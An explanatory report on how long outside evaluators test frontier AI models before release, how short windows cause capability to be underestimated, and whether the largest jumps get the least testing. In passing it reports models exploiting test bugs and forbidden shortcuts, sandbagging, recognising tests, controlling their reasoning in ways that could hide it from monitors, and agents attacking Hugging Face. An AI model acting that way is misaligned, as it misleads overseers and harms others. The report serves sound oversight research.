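# Short pre-release testing of frontier AI models, and whether the largest capability jumps get the least elicitation

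## What pre-release testing measures, and the question about large jumps

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. They write programs, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Before releasing a new model, a developer has its own staff and often some outsiders test it, partly to find out whether it could do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Outside testers have often had only days or weeks. If a short test misses some of what a model can do, it matters which models are most affected, and especially whether testers draw out abilities least fully in the models that advance furthest beyond their predecessors.

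### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the pre-release testing themselves. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic run automated tests in-house and also use "red-teaming", in which people try to get past a model's safeguards, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026).

Outside groups also test models. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments in areas including offensive hacking and laboratory planning. In response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company named the American and British government institutes and three private groups: Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. METR takes no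 payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free use of them, so the common term "contracted evaluators" does not fit all such groups. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute and the recently renamed Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They depend heavily on developers' consent. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a voluntary White House framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A month later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would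 not get to test the two companies' new models.

### What an evaluation produces

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that would make a particular harm easier. The simplest result is a score. DualChem, a test that Scale AI built with the American centre, has 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The best models answer about 67% of them correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. To decide whether a model is dangerous, somebody still has to compare its score with a threshold, usually one that the developer wrote, and judge whether the model crosses it.

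METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much judgement a pre-release evaluation can require. In its June 2026 report, METR (2026) listed the versions it had received, estimated the model's time horizon (roughly the length of task it can complete), and compared the model with the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. In some runs, the model had exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours with those runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It concluded that the model was below the Critical level largely from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable for a model that advances at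 the usual pace, but it would be misleading for one that had jumped well ahead of the trend.

Even a clean test result can overstate or understate how well a model performs in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference an "evaluation gap". Multiple-choice tests can inflate scores because models find shortcuts to the answers. Models can also perform worse in tests than elsewhere, which researchers have observed in experiments and call sandbagging.

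### Elicitation, and what its absence costs

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do. In one developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it includes fine-tuning (further training on the skill in question), better prompts, several copies of the model working together, and whatever tools raise performance most. The framework bases the amount of effort on the resources of the people who might misuse the model. This is sensible because a tester who tries less hard than an attacker would will underestimate what the attacker could get the model to do.

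Suppose a tester gives GPT-5 ninety programming tasks, each of which would take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours. The tester first pastes in each task and marks the model's single reply. The model cannot open a file or run its own code, and it solves, say, 15 tasks (an invented figure). The tester then adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so that it can run its program, read the error messages and correct itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of this length, GPT-5 with a scaffold always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, one attempt at each task yields 30 + 15 = 45 successes. If the tester allows six attempts at each task and counts the best, the model solves nearly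 all of the uncertain tasks too, for a total between 59 and 60.

The same model scores 15, 45 or 59, depending on the tester's effort. The elicitation shortfall is the gap between what thorough elicitation can get out of a model and what an evaluation measured. Here it is about 44 tasks for a tester who stopped at the plain prompt. Retries help only someone who can recognise a success, as an intruder usually can and an amateur chemist perhaps cannot.

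The numbers are partly made up, but the pattern is familiar to evaluators. *Frontier Lag* (2026) credits Apollo Research with observing that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with better elicitation. It concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about one test set-up.

### Two scales for capability

To call one jump larger than another requires a scale. Two are in common use.

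A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR times human experts on its tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's probability of success at each length. The horizon measures difficulty, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model can work unattended for four hours. The estimates are also imprecise. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main developers pointed out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The same method applied to visual computer use gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a horizon is poor evidence about biological weapons.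 METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and a large jump from today's frontier would land in that range.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's June 2026 documentation) into one score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the differences between scores are what matter. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A specialised model can score low on the ECI despite being very capable in its own field, so a modest rise in the index does not rule out a large rise in a particular skill such as hacking. Scores also shift slightly when Epoch refits the index to new data, and developers can raise them by tuning their models to popular benchmarks.

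Both scales start from scores that somebody elicited. If the elicitation was poor, the horizon and the index will be too low as well.

### Access, working time, effort and depth

"The evaluators had a week" can refer to the testing window or to working time. The testing window is the calendar time in which an evaluator has access to the model before release, and working time is the part of that window the evaluator spends on the evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests biological capabilities, disclosed that it got "4 business days (6 calendar days)" with OpenAI's Astra model, NPR reported, and a summary could give either number as the length of the test.

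Only part of the working time goes into elicitation. According to METR, staff begin a time-horizon evaluation by setting up access and debugging. They then elicit the model's abilities on a small set of practice tasks before launching about 1,000 runs on the main set. In theory those runs take a day, but the whole process takes at least one or two weeks because staff must deal with broken infrastructure and faulty tasks and check suspicious successes.

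Staff effort is measured in person-days. Three people working for four days put in 12 person-days, while one person working half-time for three weeks puts in only 7.5, despite having access for several times longer. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) assume constant staffing, so longer access always means more expert hours. This simplifies their comparison, but the public record seldom has enough detail to check the assumption.

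Depth of access is what the evaluator may do with the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, where testers send prompts and read outputs, from grey-box access, which adds options such as fine-tuning on the testers' own data, and white-box access, which gives access to the model's internal workings. Evaluators can get deeper access without a matching increase in testing effort. When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October 2026, Jacob Krell, an outside commentator and cybersecurity director at Suzu Labs, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory.

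The version tested also matters. Three weeks with an early checkpoint gives testers more time to learn how to get the best out of a model than three days with the final version, but they may miss whatever later training adds. Charnock and colleagues raise this as a drawback of long windows, since the model may change so much before release that the evaluated version no longer represents the released one. Some evaluators get both versions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

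### The question, stated formally

Take one released model and one stated earlier model, and put everything on the same scale. Let C be what the released model can do with thorough elicitation, M what the pre-release evaluation measured, and C₀ what the earlier model could do with thorough elicitation. Then

S = C − M is the elicitation shortfall, and

G = C − C₀ is the capability jump.

The claim is that S and G are positively correlated across releases, meaning that S tends to be larger when G is larger. S can be negative for a single model if shortcuts inflated its score. If the testers had only an early checkpoint, S also includes any gains the model made between that checkpoint and release.

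C appears in both S and G, so an overestimate of C makes both look larger and produces a spurious positive correlation. Calculating the jump from pre-release scores instead creates the opposite bias, because a large shortfall in the new model's score makes the jump look smaller. For example, if the true jump is 12 points and the shortfall is 5 points for the new model and 1 for the old one, the measured jump is only 8 points. A fair test would need separate estimates of C for S and G.

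Two routes lead to a positive correlation. Write T for the testing window, and treat S as depending on both G and T. Then, with other conditions equal,

dS/dG = ∂S/∂G + (∂S/∂T)(dT/dG).

The first term covers the case where the same testing window leaves a larger shortfall when the jump is larger. Suppose a week of testing misses a fifth of any model's new capability. A jump of 5 points then leaves a shortfall of 1, and a jump of 15 leaves 3. The second term covers the case where larger jumps get shorter windows. More time should reduce the shortfall, so ∂S/∂T is negative, and if T also falls as G rises, the product is positive.

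The routes can also work against each other. If the model with the 15-point jump got a longer window, and the extra time cut the missed share to a fifteenth, its shortfall would also be 1 point and the correlation would disappear. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar approach for depth of access, with black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps and white-box for step-changes. The remedy depends on which route operates, because a rule that gives every model the same window removes only the route through shorter windows.

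G is the jump at release. It excludes capability growth after the assessment, whether from better scaffolds that users build for the same model or from further training by the developer. But this later growth can be hard to separate from S, the shortfall. If a new scaffold doubles a model's score two months after release, testers may have been able to achieve part of the gain with more time, and part may depend on methods that nobody had yet invented. Only the part testers could have achieved counts toward S.

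Developers keep a safety buffer between a model's measured capability and the danger threshold. The buffer has to cover both capability growth and the shortfall in measured capability, so the sign of the correlation between them matters. If they rise together, the buffer has to absorb the largest measurement errors just when capability is rising fastest. If larger jumps instead lead to more thorough testing, the shortfall tends to be smaller when growth is larger, and a buffer of the same size protects better.

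## How long evaluators had, from GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Some developers give the dates when outside testers had access to a model, some give a round number of weeks, and many don't disclose how long testers had. Most of the disclosed figures are in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. A few more are in evaluators' own reports.

The widest collection of these figures is miclchen's Substack list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which quotes the disclosed times for models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results, and refers readers who need verified information to the original documents. A figure that rests on this list alone is therefore weaker evidence than one from a system card or an evaluator.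 OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) confirms one of the list's figures, 15 days for METR's work on those models. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, after the list ends, so its rows draw on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security lab that tested the model, and on NPR's report about evaluators.

In the table, UK AISI is the British AI Security Institute, and CAISI is the earlier name of the American government's testing centre. A dash means the source in the last column gives no information.

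| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access | Working time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting from August 2022 | – | – | miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | – | February 2024 checkpoint | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March to late June 2024 | – | Several snapshots | miclchen |
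| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | From 28 August | 12 days | – | miclchen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | From 3 September | 6 days | – | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | – | Earlier checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | – | About a week | – | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
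| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | 3 weeks | At least one checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 September | Under a week | Early snapshot | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | – | Under a week | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | 2 weeks | At least one checkpoint | miclchen |
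| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | – | 8 days from 13 November | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | – | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | From 24 January | Less than the time to release | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
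| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | – | 2 to 9 April | Two pre-release checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | – | Near-final version | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | SecureBio | 6 calendar days | 4 business days | Two checkpoints, two safeguarded configurations | NPR; OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK AISI | – | "Limited", no figure | – | OpenAI |
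| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Irregular | – | – | – | Irregular |

### From testing campaigns to single evaluators

The rows up to May 2024 describe whole testing campaigns, while each later row describes a single organisation's testing. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before release, but miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had the model. An expert who joined in January 2023 would have had it for about two months. GPT-4o's red-teamers worked with successive snapshots from early March to late June 2024, with about two and a half months of testing before release and about six weeks after it. Google gave the testing period for Gemini 1.5 Pro as a "number of weeks", which could mean three or ten.

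The first precise dates come from METR, which received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September. It had o1-preview for five working days and a weekend, and finished with both models on 9 September, three days before release. METR's time with OpenAI's models then grew from 7 days with a GPT-4.5 checkpoint in early 2025 to 15 days with o3 and o4-mini and three weeks with GPT-5. The 15-day figure is OpenAI's, while METR wrote "only three weeks" in its own report on o3. Both may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days.

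GPT-5 has the best-documented timeline. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access until release day, so four weeks is an upper limit on that access. It still appears to be the longest documented window for any recent model. Another red team spent two weeks testing prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the model reads. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent "several weeks" testing the model with more than 70 experts, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team is hardly an outside evaluator.

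METR had unusually deep access to GPT-5, as well as an unusually long time to evaluate it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation a big step forward because an automated review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Three months later, METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and had preliminary findings after ten days.

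Anthropic's disclosed windows are shorter. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before release. According to Stein and colleagues, cited by miclchen, UK AISI and Apollo each had less than a week to test the model. Anthropic described this as "fairly short notice". UK AISI had eight days to test Claude Opus 4.5, finishing a few days before release, and three working days to test Opus 4.6.

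An evaluator's testing time can be shorter than its period of access. Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday, 24 January 2026, and another two days later. The model was released on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint arrived. Apollo has indicated that its actual testing time was shorter, and it declined to give a formal assessment. CAISI's week with Opus 4.5 "included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", but it is unclear what happened on the other days.

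In 2026, SecureBio had six weekdays to test GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April, and four to test GPT-6 Astra. It had two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 to test, but OpenAI lists four versions of Astra: an ordinary pre-release checkpoint, a "helpful-only" one without the usual refusals, and two configurations with safeguards. If SecureBio divided its time evenly, it had three weekdays for each version of GPT-5.5 and one for each version of Astra.

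Astra's other evaluators worked under different conditions. Apollo had three days, but could make many requests quickly to a checkpoint with visible reasoning for only two of them. It gave the short window as one reason not to read much into the low rates of misbehaviour it found. UK AISI reported limited testing time and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card. Irregular, by contrast, praised OpenAI for the depth of evaluation it had been able to conduct, though it gave no dates either. Neither Apollo's three days nor Irregular's statement is representative of Astra's testing as a whole.

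### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it put into safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relayed their account that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, described the change as a cut from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports six months of testing for GPT-4 and days for o3.

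Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, defended the company's practice, saying it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automating tests had saved time. Automation saves time on existing tests, but it helps less with the custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts that OpenAI had promised for its misuse tests. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this kind of testing only on older, less capable models.

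Five days after the report, OpenAI released o3 with a system card that listed METR's testing time as 15 days. "Just days" is a misleading description of METR's time, but the two accounts can both be true, because the newspaper's sources were talking about staff as well as outsiders, and METR was only one of several outside testers. OpenAI gave no testing times for Apollo or the American and British government institutes, and some of them may have had only a few days.

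The comparison with GPT-4 is also uneven, because six months is the length of the whole GPT-4 campaign, while "days" is what individual testers had with o3. Nobody has published how long individual testers had with GPT-4, so the fall for a typical tester may have been much smaller than these figures suggest. Very short windows were also not new in April 2025, since METR had spent only six days on o1-preview in September 2024. The report is good evidence that people close to OpenAI's testing thought they had too little time, but weak evidence of how fast testing time fell.

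### Whether testing time shrank steadily

The table gives sixteen figures for named outside evaluators from September 2024 onwards, some for length of access and some for working time. Twelve are eight days or less, and the median is about a week. The other four range from 12 days to three weeks, and all are for METR's work on OpenAI models between September 2024 and November 2025.

This concentration makes a single trend line misleading, because the apparent trend depends on which evaluators happen to publish. If METR had published nothing, the record since September 2024 would begin with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every figure would be eight days or less. Testing time would look uniformly short, with no rise in 2025 and no fall afterwards.

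It is safer to follow one evaluator at a time. METR's working time on successive OpenAI releases rose from 6 days with o1-preview to about 7, 15 and then 21, before falling to 14. This period includes the months in which the Financial Times was reporting cuts. UK AISI tested three Claude models within five months, for under a week, eight days and three working days respectively. Apollo had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5 and later three days with Astra, which came from a different developer. SecureBio had six weekdays with one OpenAI model and four with a later one.

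Testing windows varied, and the evidence does not support a steady decline. Campaigns lasting months disappear from the table after GPT-4o, partly because later disclosures describe single organisations instead of whole campaigns. METR's testing time then grew for about a year. All five figures from 2026 are eight days or less, which may be the start of a real fall, but none of them comes from METR. The most useful addition would be METR's time with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June 2026, because that figure would extend the longest series for one evaluator and one developer. Astra does not extend the series because the main body of its card has no METR section.

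### Checkpoints and final versions

According to The Decoder, a former technical employee also said in the Financial Times report that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then went on developing them, which the employee called bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Outside evaluators often test unfinished versions of models. METR tested earlier checkpoints of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The outside assessors of o3 also had the final launch candidates, but OpenAI mentions only earlier checkpoints in its account of METR's work. METR may therefore have had the candidates but not evaluated them in the 15 days.

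How much the difference matters depends on the training that remains. OpenAI could measure this for any one model by running the same tests on the checkpoint and the released version and publishing both sets of scores. Its card for Astra has some evidence that late training can matter. OpenAI tested how well the model could control its written reasoning on request, for instance by alternating capital and small letters throughout. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the ability rose especially during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers and actions. An evaluator with a checkpoint from early in that stage would have underestimated the ability. This matters for safety because a model that controls its reasoning could hide things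 from the people monitoring it.

OpenAI's answer about o3 could still be right, since those checkpoints may have come from very late in training, when little was left to change. But "nearly identical" is a claim about particular checkpoints and particular abilities, so somebody has to check it each time.

The final version is not always the best one to test, either. Astra's safety training makes it refuse many biology questions, which lowers its scores. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, it scored 63.33%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as successes. The higher figure is an upper limit, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. A helpful-only checkpoint largely avoids this problem, so it may be more informative than the public version for measuring what someone could get out of the model after defeating its refusals.

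For these reasons, an evaluator's report is most useful when it states which version was tested and for how many days. OpenAI described the version of Astra that Apollo tested as "near-final" and "representative", which is more detail than most rows of the table contain. The description still omits how much training came afterwards.

### What the disclosed windows leave out

miclchen includes only models for which somebody stated at least an approximate duration, and notes that many others had outside evaluations of undisclosed length. It is hard to guess which way this distorts the picture. Developers may be readier to publish a generous window than an embarrassing one, but evaluators have their own reason to publish short windows, because a short window explains the limits of their findings. METR states its working time in several of its reports, and this habit probably explains much of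 its prominence in the table.

The table has no rows for Claude Mythos Preview, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon or the models of November 2026, so its coverage is thinnest for the most recent models. Their system cards may well state testing times, so the missing rows aren't evidence that developers kept the figures secret. One of the missing models is GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it is the first model OpenAI has released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

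Launches have also come close together. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from four companies between 9 and 18 November. An evaluator that works with several developers would have to test such models at the same time or turn some of them down. If it tested two models in the same week, each would get the full week but perhaps only half the staff.

A list of stated testing durations leaves out refusals, so its average overstates how much testing UK AISI gets to do. According to Kelly, Anthropic declined to submit a model to the institute in September 2026, for the second time within a month. The institute would have had no time to test that model before release.

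It can also be unclear when a testing window ends. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. OpenAI released a preview only to "trusted partners" between those dates, or perhaps while METR was still working. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the US government had asked for this restriction to allow time for capability assessments. Someone who counts the preview as the release will get a shorter window than someone who counts the public launch, so people on either side of an argument about testing time can cite the same model. For a safety decision, the relevant end point is probably the day on which people who might misuse the model can get it. But if the danger comes from the model's own actions, the window should end earlier, when the developer starts using the model internally.

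Developers' own testing is largely missing from the public timeline. OpenAI's staff had Astra before any outsider did, and the company used it internally under restrictions before making it more widely available to employees. The card describes many in-house tests without dating them. It says that one portion of the automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, in units of Nvidia's A100 chip. That could mean about eight days on 1,000 chips or twelve weeks on 100, so we can't tell from the figure how long the search took. Because the search tested safeguards, it is only indirect evidence of how hard OpenAI tried to draw out Astra's abilities. In-house testing does not necessarily make up for short outside testing periods. The people who spoke to the Financial Times said that OpenAI's own staff also had just days.

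Evaluators also differ in the resources they bring to a day of testing. Microsoft's 70 experts could put more work into GPT-5 in a day than three people could in a month. METR noted that it spent three weeks on the same model in a summer when it also published a randomised trial of AI coding tools and reported evaluations of Claude 4, Grok 4 and several Chinese models. Only part of its staff can therefore have been working on GPT-5.

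Reports rarely give both the number of people and the number of days, but both are known for one investigation of a security incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If all three attended every day, that is 18 person-days. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. AI agents can also let a small team do more analysis during a pre-release test, but the reliability of that extra work depends on how well it is checked.

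Mother Jones reported in November that Apollo is due to work inside OpenAI for four months. That is many times longer than any single evaluator's window in the table, but OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can talk to and may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds. Apollo will assess the company's internal models and safeguards, and the four months are not tied to one release. Because they could cover several models or none, they are not directly comparable to Apollo's three days with Astra.

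## What more testing time adds to a capability measurement

More testing time improves a capability measurement only if the evaluators have useful work left to do. They spend the first days mostly getting their tests to run with the new model. Later they can find out why the model fails and try other ways to help it succeed. How much a short test underestimates the model's capability depends on how much the work they didn't get to would have raised the score.

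### From first connection to report

Evaluators first connect the model to the test software and check that requests go through, that the model can use its tools, and that the software can read its replies. Testing an agent, a model that acts on a computer over many steps, takes more preparation than asking it a list of questions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, names three extra concerns: the agent's reliability, the design of the scaffold, and the set-up of the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the agent works).

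The next job is to remove failures that the model didn't cause. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent tests depend on many pieces of software, and a bug in any of them can make a task unsolvable. METR's guidelines (2024) distinguish these "spurious" failures, such as those caused by a file missing from the sandbox, from "real" ones, such as the model losing track of its plan. Evaluators can count a spuriously failed run as a success, patch it by hand, or fix the cause and run the task again.

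Evaluators then adapt the prompts and the scaffold. METR's guidelines describe a loop in which evaluators run the model on practice tasks, identify the main causes of failure, improve the scaffold or train the model further, and repeat. Evaluators should not correct real failures that appear in the final test, since they would then be tuning the model to the tasks that decide its score. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation raised performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. The institute also calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and warns that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. Evaluators can therefore start with the set-up that worked best on the last model, but they should expect to adapt it for the next one.

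Running the attempts is the most mechanical step and may take only a day. Reading the transcripts, the records of what the model did in each run, is harder to speed up. A pass rate shows how often an agent failed but not why, and UK AISI notes that an agent may have refused an action for safety reasons or struggled with a tool. Evaluators also have to look for undeserved successes, and CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends searching for them actively. Either problem can require evaluators to repair a task or change a prompt, then rerun part of the test, before they can write a report they trust.

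A plausible schedule for a one-week window would give one working day each to connection and repairs, prompts, runs, transcripts and the report. This leaves no time to build a new scaffold. If evaluators discover from the transcripts on Thursday that a tool was broken, they can re-run a few tasks overnight or mention the problem in the report. So a one-week window mainly removes the second round of work, in which evaluators would use what they learned from the first.

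### What evaluators give up when time is short

Charnock and colleagues draw a similar line at three weeks. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use basic prompting and public benchmarks to find obvious vulnerabilities and estimate capabilities roughly, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones, build custom scaffolds or re-run failed tests. With 20 working days or more, evaluators can do all of this and repeat runs often enough to reduce statistical noise. miclchen lists no working time longer than three weeks for any named outside evaluator since September 2024.

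Charnock and colleagues base this claim on published evaluation reports, earlier literature and discussions with experts. They did not test it by giving several teams the same model for different lengths of time. The claim is plausible, but the three-week threshold is probably less exact than it sounds. METR can deal with faulty tasks within one or two weeks, so an experienced team with its tests ready can do some adapting and re-running in less than three weeks.

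Charnock and colleagues also suggest that deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short testing window. If evaluators can see the probability the model gave to each possible next token, they can estimate its performance from fewer runs. That would help with noise, but evaluators would still need time to build a scaffold.

Apollo Research met this limit when it tested the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, that is, whether the model would deceive people or work against them. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, preliminary tests found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. A model may behave well because it suspects a test, so the good behaviour was weak evidence, and repeating the same tests would not have solved the problem. Apollo thought it needed "substantial further experiments", which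 it expected to take significant time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. It added that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

UK AISI did report results on Opus 4.6 after three working days. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research, compared it with two earlier Claude models, and found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for each of the earlier models, but when asked which of two conversations was the test, it was right 80% of the time. UK AISI therefore had much the same doubt as Apollo. It warned alongside its findings that the model might behave differently outside a test, and that its tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

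The two cases suggest that a few days can be enough to run a prepared test but too few to deal with a surprise. Both cases involved alignment testing, though, and a capability test may be easier to fix when something goes wrong, for instance by using a helpful-only version of the model. A longer window also might not have produced an assessment, since Apollo could have spent a month on new experiments and still found them inconclusive.

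### Experiments that vary the effort and keep the model

Holding the model fixed shows more cleanly what effort adds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the computing effort a model may spend on a task. It reports tests of six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks of programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, all in one simple scaffold. The limit for each run was between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, far more than published tests usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the limit was 5 million tokens, compared with the usual 64,000.

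Two further changes let the models use the larger budgets. When a run exceeded a model's context window, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could also submit up to 999 answers in each run. In half the runs it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. The experiment had 398 tasks and ten runs of each task per model, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs.

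Scores kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks). Gains on the other benchmarks were weaker. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, and feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro (software-engineering tasks). The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports improvements of about 25% on software tasks between one and ten million tokens, and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam up to five million. About 8% of hacking tasks were solved only with budgets above ten million tokens, and some took 50 million.

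These results make it hard to tell where the gains level off. The experiment stopped at five million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam, ten million for TerminalBench and 50 million for the separate hacking tasks, and larger budgets may have produced further gains. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can flatten a curve, so a plateau can be misleading. They deliberately kept their methods simple and treat the results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

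A larger token budget also requires money and computing capacity more than staff time. An evaluator can change a setting and run hundreds of tasks in parallel, if the developer allows that many requests. A well-funded team could remove much of this part of the elicitation shortfall within a week. That is harder for a team like Apollo, which could send requests to GPT-6 Astra at a high rate for only two days.

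Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 contains several smaller comparisons of different kinds of effort. In the table, a harness is the software that connects a model to a test, including its scaffold. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model and test | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | A prompt asking for more tool use and testing | 80.8% | 81.4% |
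| Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Effort setting from low to medium | 55.1% | 61.1% |
| Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Effort setting from medium to maximum | 61.1% | 65.4% |
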